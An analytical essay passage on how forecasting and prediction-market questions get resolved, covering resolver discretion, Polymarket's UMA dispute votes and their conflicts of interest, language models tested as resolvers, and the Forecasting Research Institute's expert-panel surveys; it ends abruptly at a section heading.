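*Resolver discretion* is the range of outcomes a resolver could declare without breaking the written criteria. If Congress had passed no law mentioning AI in 2025, RAND would have had to resolve its question on AI regulation as No. Because Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, RAND could defend either Yes or No, and it declared No.

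A resolver makes an *error* by declaring an outcome that the criteria rule out. Metaculus did so when it resolved the question on troop deployments to American cities as Yes.

*Bad faith* concerns the resolver's motive and doesn't require an error. If the criteria allow both answers, a resolver who has bet on No can declare No, and anyone who checks the verdict against the criteria will find nothing wrong. For the same reason, an honest resolver with wide discretion can't easily disprove an accusation of bad faith.

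Discretion also changes what a forecast means. Let *a* be the chance that events will leave Yes as the only permitted outcome, *d* the chance that they will permit both Yes and No, and *h* the chance that the resolver then picks Yes. If the resolver makes no errors and never annuls, the best forecast is

P(Yes) = *a* + *dh*.

With *a* at 5% and *d* at 20%, the final percentage can be anywhere from 5% to 25%, depending only on the resolver. More precise criteria make *d* smaller. A resolver who publishes reasons for past decisions makes *h* easier to predict, which helps forecasters but not a reader who sees only that percentage.

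### The letter and the intent of a question

When the criteria allow two outcomes, the resolver needs some other reason to choose one, such as the question's purpose. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a man who bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a cease-fire. Israel then agreed to a truce with the Lebanese government. He had a good case on the literal wording, because Hezbollah is not the Lebanese government. But his opponents could reply that the question was meant to ask whether Israel and Hezbollah would stop fighting.

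People who favour resolving questions by the letter of the criteria mostly want predictability. Forecasters can read the criteria before they forecast, but they can't be sure what the writer intended. Fixed wording also protects them from a resolver they don't trust, which matters more as the group of forecasters becomes larger and more varied.

People who favour resolving a question by its intent are usually thinking of those who will use the forecast. Suppose a question asks whether Congress will pass an AI bill, identified by its number. If Congress puts the bill's entire text into a defence spending act, a literal resolver will declare No, although the policy has become law. An official who relied on the forecast to learn whether the policy would become law would have learned only whether the bill was likely to pass under its own number.

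Accountants have a similar disagreement. American accounting standards rely heavily on detailed rules, while international standards leave more to general principles. Detailed rules make an accountant's work easier to check, but they encourage companies to look for transactions that the rules don't cover. Principles are harder to evade, but they work only if the accountants are honest. Both approaches require judgment, which in forecasting can be exercised by the question writer before the question opens or by the resolver afterwards.

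A common compromise is to follow clear wording even when the result is disappointing, and to use the question's intent only when the wording is unclear. But people disagree about what is clear. Few people would have called the word "suit" ambiguous before traders on Polymarket bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear one. A resolver therefore still needs discretion to decide whether the wording is clear.

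Polymarket combines the two approaches. Under its documentation, a market's rules take priority over its title, while any context that Polymarket adds later should not change the question's fundamental intent (Nechepurenko 2026, *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*). Writers could easily improve on this by including a question's purpose in its criteria. For a question on AI pauses, they could explain that it is about whether a company slowed its work on more capable models. Forecasters and the resolver would then have the same description of the intent.

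### Administrators, authors, exchanges, voters and councils

The resolver's identity affects how much discretion is tolerable, because different resolvers have different knowledge and different reasons to favour an outcome.

| Resolver | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Metaculus, Good Judgment | They have no bets on the outcome and see many similar cases | A small staff has to follow many subjects |
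| Question author | Manifold | The author knows what the question was for | The author may hold a position and needs nobody's agreement |
| Exchange | Kalshi | One regulated company is responsible | It decides between its own customers, with no outside vote |
| Token holders | Polymarket | Many people can take part, and the votes are on a public blockchain | Voters may have bets on the outcome |
| Expert council | AI Forecasting Resolution Council | Members understand technical evidence | The best-informed members may work for the companies concerned |

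Kalshi's operations team checks each outcome against sources named in the contract, and an Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026). Kalshi told Barron's that it avoids disputes by writing contracts with "provisions for all possible event scenarios", but its contract on AI pauses is too loosely worded to meet that standard.

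Question writers can give a council of experts discretion over how a question resolves. In 2019, Terraform and Goldhaber's *AI Forecasting Infrastructure* introduced the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of researchers with technical expertise in AI, to expand the range of questions that people could usefully forecast. For example, a layperson can check whether a company published a benchmark score, but it takes a specialist to judge whether two systems' scores are comparable when the companies tested them differently.

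The same project included the AI Forecasting Dictionary and a database of 76 questions with detailed resolution conditions. The dictionary gives writers standard definitions, which leave less to discretion, and the council provides someone competent to judge the rest. Metaculus's resolution council handles ambiguous or disputed outcomes, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus resolution council*. A council has to last until its questions resolve, and many questions about AI run for a decade or more.

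### How Polymarket settles a dispute

Polymarket's international platform is the best-documented system because its disputes leave records on a public blockchain. UMA, a separate cryptocurrency project, runs the procedure:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond. The proposal can be Yes, No or a 50–50 split, or that it is too early to tell.
2. Other people have a set period to challenge the proposal by putting up money of their own. If nobody does, the proposal stands.
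3. The first challenge resets the question, and someone must propose an outcome again.
4. If someone challenges the new proposal, holders of UMA's token vote.

The reset gives people an easy way to deal with careless proposals, such as a Yes submitted before the event has finished, but it leaves little time for new evidence. Nechepurenko found that the median wait for the next proposal was between 5 and 48 minutes, depending on the version of Polymarket's contracts.

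A vote takes two to four days. Voters commit to hidden votes and later reveal them, and each token counts as one vote. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their staked tokens to those on the winning side.

This penalty is supposed to keep voters honest, but it punishes them for disagreeing with the other voters. Someone who thinks that Yes is correct but that No will win can expect to lose tokens by voting Yes. Several people told DL News, a cryptocurrency news site, that the outcomes of disputes could be swayed. One said the way to do it was to push arguments just as UMA token holders voted, so that opponents posted theirs too late.

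A voter who also has a bet faces a second incentive. Suppose she believes Yes is correct, but she would receive *B* dollars if No won. Let *S* be the value of her stake, *f* the fraction she loses for voting with the losing side, *w* the chance that Yes wins, and π the chance that her vote decides the result. Voting No raises her expected payout from the bet by π*B* and adds about (2*w* − 1)*fS* in expected penalties. Voting against her own judgment therefore pays if

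π*B* > (2*w* − 1)*fS*.

Suppose a voter has a $1 million stake, faces a 0.1% penalty and has bet $100,000 on No. If Yes has a 90% chance of winning, falsely voting No costs her about $800 on average, so it is profitable if her vote has more than a 0.8% chance of being decisive. If each side has a 50% chance of winning, the expected cost is zero. The penalty therefore deters false votes well when nearly everyone agrees about the facts, but poorly when the vote is close.

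Polymarket also has more influence than this procedure suggests. In March 2026 President Trump told reporters that he had spoken to China's president, Xi Jinping, about the Iran war. People had bet about $12 million on Polymarket on whether the two would talk that month. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), published in Barron's, reports that the price of Yes climbed to 96.5 cents on March 29 without any fresh news. Someone who controlled roughly 10% of the vote had announced on Discord, a chat service, that they were voting Yes.

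Polymarket then declared there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken in March. Chinese state media, which often reports such calls, had not confirmed one. Dozens of voters switched sides and the market resolved No. The traders were forecasting a vote, so the 96.5% was not strong evidence of a phone call.

Polymarket can also reject a verdict. In June 2024, UMA's voters found insufficient evidence that Donald Trump's son Barron had been involved in creating a cryptocurrency token. According to DL News, Polymarket then promised a "near-term solution" to protect the market's integrity. Devor mentions a dispute, apparently this one, in which Polymarket publicly disagreed with the vote and refunded traders. Nechepurenko writes that the contracts' code lets administrators pause a question, reset it, or resolve it by hand after a waiting period, although you can't tell from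 the code how often they have done so.

### How often traders dispute an outcome

Estimates of how common disputes are differ about fivefold, mainly because people count different things. Nechepurenko reconstructed the history of 185,550 questions from blockchain records and found 1,604 disputes. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) uses data taken from Polymarket's own records in October 2025. Polymarket gave Barron's a figure for votes.

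| What the source counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1,604 disputes per 185,550 questions | 0.86% | Nechepurenko |
| 1,604 disputes per 159,447 proposals | 1.0% | Nechepurenko |
| 558 disputed events out of 140,582 | 0.40% | Wen and colleagues |
| Markets that went to a vote, over 12 months | 0.21% | Polymarket, in Devor |

Nechepurenko's total includes first challenges that only reset a question, and a question with two challenges counts twice. Polymarket's figure includes only disputes that reached a vote. The two figures are therefore compatible, though they also cover different periods.

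These rates are all low, but they are weak evidence about contested social facts, because a platform can open thousands of markets on football scores and cryptocurrency prices, and nearly all of them will resolve without argument. Nobody has published a dispute rate for Polymarket's questions on AI policy. The lack of a dispute is also weak evidence that a verdict was right, because a challenger has to risk money and may decide that a small market isn't worth it.

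The percentages make the sums involved look small, but Wen and colleagues put the trading volume of disputed events at about $972 million. The number of disputes is also growing. Osipovich and Kessler counted more than 1,150 disputed bets in 2026 by mid-May, already more than in all of 2025.

### Who casts the votes

The Journal's investigation also examined the voters. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, reports three of its findings:

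- The ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes.
- At least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts.
- In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome.

The last finding counts a dispute even if only one voter with a few tokens had a stake in the outcome, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of voters had one. Outlook Money reports that a Bloomberg analysis found similar concentration over a longer period, with nine wallets casting roughly half of all token votes on Polymarket's markets in three years.

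Barron's found conflicts much more often. In a random sample of 50 markets that went to a vote over four months, 36 (72%) had at least one voter with an active bet. Sampling error gives a range of about 58% to 83%, so chance can't explain the gap from the Journal's one in five. The two newspapers probably used different periods, different methods for linking wallets or different definitions of a stake. Both could also have missed voters who kept their bets and tokens in unconnected wallets.

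In all 36 cases, the voters Barron's identified had voted for the side they had bet on. Honest voters would produce this pattern too, because someone who reads the criteria and concludes that No is correct has good reason both to bet on No and to vote for it. A better test would compare these people with voters who had no bet on the same market, or check whether people changed their reading of the criteria after changing their position.

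UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the conflicted votes in its sample had not changed any result. Even if that is true, a large holder can apparently move a market's price just by announcing her vote, as in the market on Trump and Xi. A prominent voter known as Scout defended voting on his own bets, telling the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point, since few people without a bet will spend hours studying the evidence on a celebrity's pregnancy unless they are paid to do such work, as Metaculus's administrators and Kalshi's staff are.

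To deter hostile takeovers, the system relies on enough tokens costing more than a false verdict could earn. In May 2026, UMA's tokens were worth about $46 million in total, so half of them would have cost $23 million at the market price. Buying that many would push the price up, and the tokens would probably lose most of their value after an obvious fraud. But an attacker needs only a majority of the votes cast, not of all tokens. Some of Polymarket's markets have had trading volumes in the hundreds of millions of dollars, though volume overstates what an attacker could win because the same contract can change hands many times.

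*Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation. Polymarket's newer American platform doesn't use UMA. *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026) reports that by October the company was testing a rebuilt version of its system with "modular oracles". An oracle is whatever supplies the outcome to the contract, so a modular design could make it easier to use different resolvers for different markets.

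### A suit, a peace and a late disclosure

Whoever decides the outcome can gain discretion from a vague noun, an adjective about the future, or a gap between an event and the news of it, as three large disputes show.

In the first market, traders bet on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025. He had worn military-style clothing in public since the Russian invasion of 2022. During that period, he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that the pieces didn't match and that he wore no tie. People proposed both Yes and No as the outcome, others challenged both proposals, and UMA's voters chose No.

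Everyone could see the photographs, so more evidence would not have helped. People disagreed about the literal meaning of "suit", and the question's intent supported either answer, because he had clearly dressed more formally than usual but had not adopted the standard dress of other leaders. The voters had discretion to choose either verdict. Traders complained that a few large holders had decided the result, and Lambur denied that anyone had manipulated it. The verdict alone can't show who was right, since honest voters could also have chosen No. The Defiant, another cryptocurrency news site, put the size of this market at $237 million.

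The second market concerned peace with Iran. On June 15, Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that traders disagreed about whether an interim agreement met a requirement for "permanent" peace. A literal reader has a good argument for No, because "interim" normally means something else will follow. Someone who cared mainly about whether the fighting would stop could argue for Yes.

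The word "permanent" causes a further problem because nobody can know on the day of signing whether a peace will last. A resolver who must decide within days can only examine what the agreement promises. The question is then about the agreement's text, while many readers will assume it is about the end of a war. A question on whether governments will "permanently" ban some kind of AI system would have the same problem. The question writer could instead require an agreement with no expiry date.

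The third market was on whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin as its main asset, would sell any. Strategy sold some in May 2026, before the deadline, but disclosed the sale only after the deadline. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* describes a clarification that Polymarket issued on June 1. Traders then disputed the outcome, and the question went to UMA's voters. The Defiant put the amount in dispute at $85 million.

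A clairvoyant could have given the date of the sale, but it was unclear whether the deadline applied to the sale or to the public evidence of it. Questions about AI companies are especially prone to this problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their 2026 training pauses after the pauses had begun. If a question's deadline were December 31, a company could stop training on December 20 and announce it on January 5. Question writers can avoid the dispute by setting one deadline for the event and a later one for the evidence.

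### Language models as question writers and resolvers

A language model has no tokens or bets at stake, and it can read hundreds of pages about a dispute in minutes. Several teams have therefore tested whether models can write and resolve questions.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and resolves forecasting questions, built at FutureSearch, a company that develops AI forecasters. The system drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Separate model-based agents then searched the web and rated each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent would be able to resolve it. The system kept only 1,499 questions, about one in nine, after filtering on these ratings and removing duplicates.

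Three copies of an agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro later resolved the questions, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 decided when the three disagreed. To check the results, an expert forecaster resolved a random sample of 100 questions, spending an average of 13 minutes on each. The forecaster found four mistakes: a wrong Yes, a wrong No, and two answers to questions that should have had none.

The expert thought that 3 of the 100 questions needed annulment. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of about 4% for their system, against a historical rate of about 8% for human-written questions on Metaculus, and they conclude that their questions are at least as good. But with only three annulments, the 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus figure. The comparison also favors the system because its questions covered less than three months, while many Metaculus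 questions run for years, leaving more time for sources to disappear and assumptions to fail.

Selecting questions that are easy to check also lowers the annulment rate. The system rejected any draft that an agent wasn't very sure it could resolve, which would remove most questions about contested social facts. Even after this filtering, outside forecasters rated 12 of 149 questions (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, twice the estimated annulment rate. The two figures are consistent because an ambiguous question can still be resolved if the ambiguity doesn't affect the answer.

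The automated resolver also annulled only 5 of the 1,499 questions (0.3%), and Opus 4.5 made all five annulments. The Gemini agents tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the sources. Forecasters would therefore have received scores on some questions that had no valid answer.

The agents' disagreements roughly measure how much discretion they had. Two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, or 4.7%. An agent with differently worded instructions disagreed with each of them on 100 to 102 questions, or about 6.7%. So the prompt can change the verdict even when the criteria and the model stay the same. A platform that uses a model to resolve questions should publish the prompt along with the criteria.

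Kota tested whether several models could correct each other. Three small or older models answered 1,189 Kalshi questions using the same evidence, and Kota compared their answers with Kalshi's verdicts. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 83.4% of the time. If three models were each right 82% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. The actual gain was much smaller because the models tended to fail on the same questions.

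Letting the models debate reduced accuracy to about 76%, because some models switched from correct answers to wrong ones that other models had stated confidently. Accuracy exceeded 92% for sports and financial questions but was below 67% for questions about companies, the category most like questions about an AI pause. Current models would probably do better on all of these, but better research can't settle a question whose criteria allow two answers.

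Kota found that the three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and that 97.9% of those answers matched Kalshi's. A platform could resolve such cases automatically and leave the rest to people. For questions about AI companies, it should avoid relying on one company's model, because Claude might otherwise resolve a question about whether Anthropic had paused.

### What agreement with a vote measures

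Wen and colleagues ran a harder test, in which five models with web access tried to reproduce the outcomes of 259 Polymarket markets, all of them disputed. Each model answered three times, and the researchers used its majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched 232 outcomes (89.6%), while the weakest model matched 71.4%.

The researchers told the models to use only information from before each decision, but a model searching the web could still have found the result. It could also have found news stories or market prices showing which side people expected to win. A model that picked the expected winner would have matched many of the decisions without interpreting the criteria.

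Even a clean result would measure only reliability, which is how often two judges give the same answer, and not validity, which is whether that answer is right. If UMA's voters were wrong about Zelenskyy's suit, a model that agreed with them was wrong too. Suppose each of the 259 markets had a right answer and the voters found it 80% of the time. A model that disagreed with them in 10.4% of cases could then be right anywhere from about 70% to 90% of the time. Accuracy is undefined in cases where the voters had discretion to choose either answer.

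To measure validity, researchers would need a standard that doesn't depend on the vote. They could ask people with no bets on the markets to read the criteria and the evidence without knowing the outcome, and to mark each market as Yes, No or open to either answer. The 27 markets on which DeepSeek and UMA differed would be a good place to start.

### Does the wording matter?

Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict disputes from a market's rules. On a set of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed markets, where guessing would be right half the time, the models' accuracy ranged from 40% to 57%. The researchers concluded that clear wording doesn't seem to be decisive, and that disputes come mainly from events, such as conflicting reports and slow official confirmation.

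This is partly convincing, because sport was the largest category of disputed events, at 31.5%, and arguments over sports results are unlikely to involve deep conceptual disagreement. Someone can also challenge a proposal simply because it came too early. But the test can't show that wording hardly matters, because vague wording causes a dispute only when something happens that the wording doesn't clearly cover. If Zelenskyy had worn his usual clothes throughout June 2025, the market would probably have resolved No without a challenge, and the same rules would have been in the undisputed group.

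Some simple arithmetic shows how much this limits the test. Suppose half of all markets have vague rules and that vagueness doubles the risk of a dispute. Two thirds of disputed markets would then be vague, along with about half of undisputed ones. A model that recognised vagueness perfectly, and predicted a dispute whenever it saw it, would be right

½ × ⅔ + ½ × ½ ≈ 58%

of the time. The best model in the experiment scored 57%. If vagueness quadrupled the risk, the perfect model would still reach only 65%. Low accuracy is therefore compatible with wording being an important cause of disputes.

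The model that scored 40% did worse than guessing, by more than bad luck would likely explain. Perhaps it treated detailed rules as a sign that a market was unlikely to be disputed, while writers at Polymarket add the most detail to markets they expect to cause trouble. Markets with long rules would then be disputed more often, even if the rules prevented many disputes.

A fairer test would hold the event constant and change the wording. Platforms often ask about the same event in different terms, as Metaculus and Polymarket did with American AI legislation. Researchers could collect such pairs and see which version led to more disputes or annulments. They could also have several resolvers judge the same invented events under different sets of criteria, and count how often the resolvers disagreed under each set.

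## Questions that ask what a panel of experts will say

Traders on Polymarket often end up forecasting a vote, even when the market's rules are about something else. A question writer can also make the vote the explicit subject by asking what a named group of people will say on a future date. Settling a question by what people say, rather than by an outside record, is called *intersubjective resolution*. It suits contested social facts because a clairvoyant could count the answers even if nobody agreed on what the words meant. The forecasts are harder to interpret, though, because they predict what experts will say about AI rather than what will happen with AI.

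### How fast will experts say AI has progressed?

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report on its first three rounds, which included 339 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The first round, in summer 2025, described three scenarios for the end of 2030. These are some of their details:

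| Scenario | Software | Writing | Household robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do about half of the freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | Respectable short stories | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly |
| Moderate | AI can do almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | Novels that publishers would accept with normal editing | Load one in any US home, as fast as most people |
| Rapid | No human freelancer does better than AI | Novels of Pulitzer Prize quality | Wash up in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing too |

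The scenarios describe what AI can do for no more than a professional would be paid, whether or not anyone uses it. The survey then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. In December 2030 the institute will ask the panel, or a similar one, to choose a scenario and will count the answers.

On average, the experts predicted that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" and 28% "slow", which leaves about half for "moderate". But the institute's report, released on November 10, 2025, said the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the world most closely matching the rapid scenario, although the experts had not been asked for that probability. The report used this figure as evidence that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do.

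### From a belief to a verdict

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out the mismatch ten days after the release. A pseudonymous blogger, titotal, then worked out how much it could matter. The report had mixed up three questions:

- **Progress:** Will AI progress be rapid by the end of 2030?
- **Verdict:** Will "rapid" be the panel's most common answer?
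- **Share:** What percentage of the panel will answer "rapid"?

The survey asked the share question, a footnote described the verdict question, and the main text presented the results as answers to the progress question.

To answer the verdict question, a forecaster has to allow for two kinds of error by the panel. Let *p* be her probability that progress will be rapid. The panel's *hit rate* is the chance that it says "rapid" if progress is rapid, and its *false-alarm rate* is the chance that it says "rapid" if progress is not. The panel can reach a verdict of "rapid" in either case, so the two probabilities add up:

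P(verdict) = hit rate × *p* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *p*).

In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects the panel to have a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20. Her probability of the verdict is then

0.90 × 0.23 + 0.20 × 0.77 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 0.36.

A reader who took her 36% as the chance of rapid progress would overstate her belief by more than half. The panel doesn't have to lean towards "rapid" for this to happen. If it errs 10% of the time in each direction, the answer is still 28%, because there are many more ways to be wrong about an unlikely event when it doesn't happen than when it does. The gap between the two probabilities is

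P(verdict) − *p* = false-alarm rate × (1 − *p*) − (1 − hit rate) × *p*.

When *p* is small, false alarms are more likely than misses. If the error rates are equal, false alarms and misses cancel out at *p* = 50%, and above that the verdict is less likely than the event. The two probabilities are equal at every value of *p* only if the panel never makes a mistake.

The formula assumes that progress either is or isn't rapid, an assumption that fits contested social facts poorly. Suppose that in 2030 AI writes prizewinning novels and outperforms every freelance programmer, but robots still can't clean a kitchen. An expert who cares most about software will call that rapid progress and consider a panel verdict of "moderate" wrong. Another expert may consider that verdict correct. The two could agree about every future event and vote but still give the panel different error rates, because they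 define "rapid" differently.

### A share of votes is not a probability

The share question asks for an amount, not a probability. Bouchard compares it to an election forecast: a candidate who is predicted to win 55% of the vote could easily have an 80% or 90% chance of winning.

What a forecaster should answer also depends on how the institute scores her. Suppose *X* is the share of panelists who will say "rapid", and she answers *s*. Under squared error, her expected penalty is

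E[(*s* − *X*)²] = Var(*X*) + (*s* − E[*X*])²,

so she should report the mean of *X*. Under absolute error, |*s* − *X*|, she should report the median.

A slightly adapted version of titotal's example shows how much the scoring rule can change an expert's forecast even when her beliefs stay the same. She expects 49 of 57 panelists to say "rapid" if progress is rapid and 11 to say so if it isn't, and she gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The mean is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11, or about 20 panelists, so under squared error she should forecast that 35% of the panel will say "rapid". Under absolute error she should forecast 19%, because 11 panelists is the more likely result.

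Bouchard raised a related puzzle. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 51% chance that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull will erupt by 2050, and is asked what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that it has erupted. The true figure will be close to 0% or 100%, so Bouchard thought the expert would have to answer 100%, and switch to 0% if her probability fell to 49%. That is right if answers are scored by absolute error, but under squared error the best answer is 51%, the expert's probability of an eruption.

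LEAP uses squared error for questions like this one, so the institute could have read the answers as probabilities if two conditions held: the panel would be unanimous and correct, and respondents would work out the best answer under the scoring rule. Unanimity is likely for an eruption, but not for a choice among three descriptions of AI progress. If respondents did follow the scoring rule, an answer of 23% could reflect very different beliefs:

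| Share saying "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share saying "rapid" if it isn't | Chance of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 70% | 0% | 33% |

An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could also answer 23% if she expects 23% of her colleagues to disagree with her.

Most respondents probably did not make such calculations. The question and its scenarios run to three and a half pages, and the task is not restated at the end. According to titotal, David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, later said he had misread the question. The institute had to drop another LEAP question, on AI in classrooms, because forecasters interpreted it in opposing ways. Some of the answers behind the 23% are therefore probably direct estimates of the chance of rapid progress, but nobody can tell which ones.

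### The institute's defense and correction

The institute's main defense was that it wanted to score the forecasts. Experts may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count how many panelists chose each one. This is a good reason to ask about the panel, but the institute could also have included the progress question and handled it like another question in the same survey, which asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies. The institute told respondents that this question would never resolve because it was "inherently subjective", and offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead.

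Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also argued that asking about the panel separates an individual's views from the group's. He imagined a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob can still make a useful prediction about his colleagues, and a researcher can reward him if he is right. But titotal objected that a single answer can't separate the two. One person may give "rapid" a 50% chance because she thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it. Another may give the same forecast because she thinks the panel will answer at random.

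Karger added that the criticism had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which was supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted this as fair, but noted that only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general and that people tend to quote single figures.

By December 2, 2025, the institute had changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. That month, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still wrote on his blog that experts saw "only a 23% chance" of rapid progress.

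The institute's researchers have since asked for probabilities more directly, but when they report the results, they still tend to treat forecasts of the panel's verdict as forecasts of the event. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used the same three scenarios in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked respondents for the probability that each scenario would be the one a panel of experts most often chose, and told them to consider how far experts might disagree. But they describe each answer as a "subjective probability" that the scenario itself will come about.

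LEAP also asked a verdict question about AGI in its survey of April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050.

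The institute's heading presents these answers as forecasts of AGI itself, with a median date of 2050. It omits both the panel and the "if". Someone who held both median views would put the chance of a majority verdict by 2050 at only 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%.

The long window affects the panel's error rates too. If the panel votes every year, one majority that wrongly declares AGI is enough to resolve the question Yes too early. Suppose each vote had an independent 1% chance of producing such a majority. Over 70 votes, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50%. Real votes would be far from independent, since many of the same people would be judging similar systems, so the true chance would be lower, though still higher than for a single vote.

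### Was the slow scenario slow?

Bouchard's original complaint was about the scenarios, and it would apply even if the survey had asked the progress question. Respondents had only three options, and the slowest included robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. Bouchard considered this close to AGI and put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. Calling it "slow" could have led respondents to treat it as the minimum, and so to expect more progress than they otherwise would.

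Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, replied that respondents had to choose the *best-matching* scenario, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. The institute had tested a version with a section on current capabilities, but a longer survey tires respondents and makes their answers worse. Murphy agreed that the report should have included the words "best matching".

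We can't tell from these replies whether the label "slow" influenced the answers. To measure the effect, the institute would need to give different versions of the question to randomly chosen groups. The way a question is presented can make an enormous difference. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. Murphy regards that as a special problem with very small probabilities. This is plausible, but the scenario labels could still have had an effect.

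### Paying forecasters when no outcome will arrive

LEAP's panelists will vote after seeing what happened, but for some questions nobody can wait that long, and no later vote would settle others. For these questions, researchers have designed ways to pay forecasters by comparing their forecasts with each other.

Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed a scoring method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). The organizer recruits two groups of skilled forecasters and asks each person to predict the median forecast of the other group. A forecaster who predicts *r* when that median is *m* receives a payment that falls as (*r* − *m*)² rises. The organizer can pay everyone as soon as both groups have answered.

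If a forecaster expects the other group to work hard and judge well, her own careful estimate should be her best guide to the group's median. In an online experiment on questions that did have answers, people paid this way were about as accurate as people paid under an ordinary proper scoring rule.

This depends on her having no reason to expect the other group to be wrong. Suppose she works at an AI company and knows it is about to stop a training run. She puts the chance of a pause at 80% but expects outsiders to say 30%. Her best report is then 30%, and the organizer never learns what she knows. The two groups could also coordinate on any number they liked, which is one reason to keep them apart.

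Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen took a different approach in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023). Forecasters arrive one at a time, see the earlier reports and add their own. After each report the market closes with some fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else receives a payment based on the final report, *R*. A forecaster who moved the market from *a* to *b* gets

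*R* ln(*b* / *a*) + (1 − *R*) ln((1 − *b*) / (1 − *a*)).

A forecaster earns money by moving the market towards where it will end. If she moves it from 30% to 50% and the final report is 60%, she earns about 0.17 units. If later forecasters move it back to 30% and it ends there, she loses about 0.08 units.

Her best report is her expected value of *R*. If the last forecaster is honest and knows everything she knows and more, that expected value is her own probability. She may expect new evidence to change the estimate, but she can't expect it to rise or fall on average, or she would already have changed her mind. The market compares her report with a better-informed probability rather than a fallible panel's Yes or No, so the false-alarm rate doesn't distort her report as it does in a verdict question.

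The guarantee is only approximate, because she can also influence the people who come after her. It assumes that forecasters start from the same prior beliefs, reason correctly from the evidence, have private evidence with independent errors, and expect each other to be honest.

Neither method can detect a mistake that everyone shares. Suppose nearly all forecasters have read the same misleading article and put the chance of a pause at 40%, while one knows the article is wrong and puts the chance at 10%. Under reciprocal scoring, she scores highest by reporting 40%. In a self-resolving market, she can move the estimate to 10%. She gains about 0.23 units if the others infer that she knows something, and loses about 0.31 if they ignore her and return the estimate to 40%. The market therefore lets her try to persuade the others, but it rewards her for succeeding whether or not she is right.

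A shared definition causes the same problem. If everyone takes "rapid progress" to mean progress in programming, both methods will produce a forecast about programming, and no outcome will reveal that the narrower meaning was substituted. Similarly, V-Dem's model can't correct for experts who all become stricter together.

### Recovering an expert's own belief

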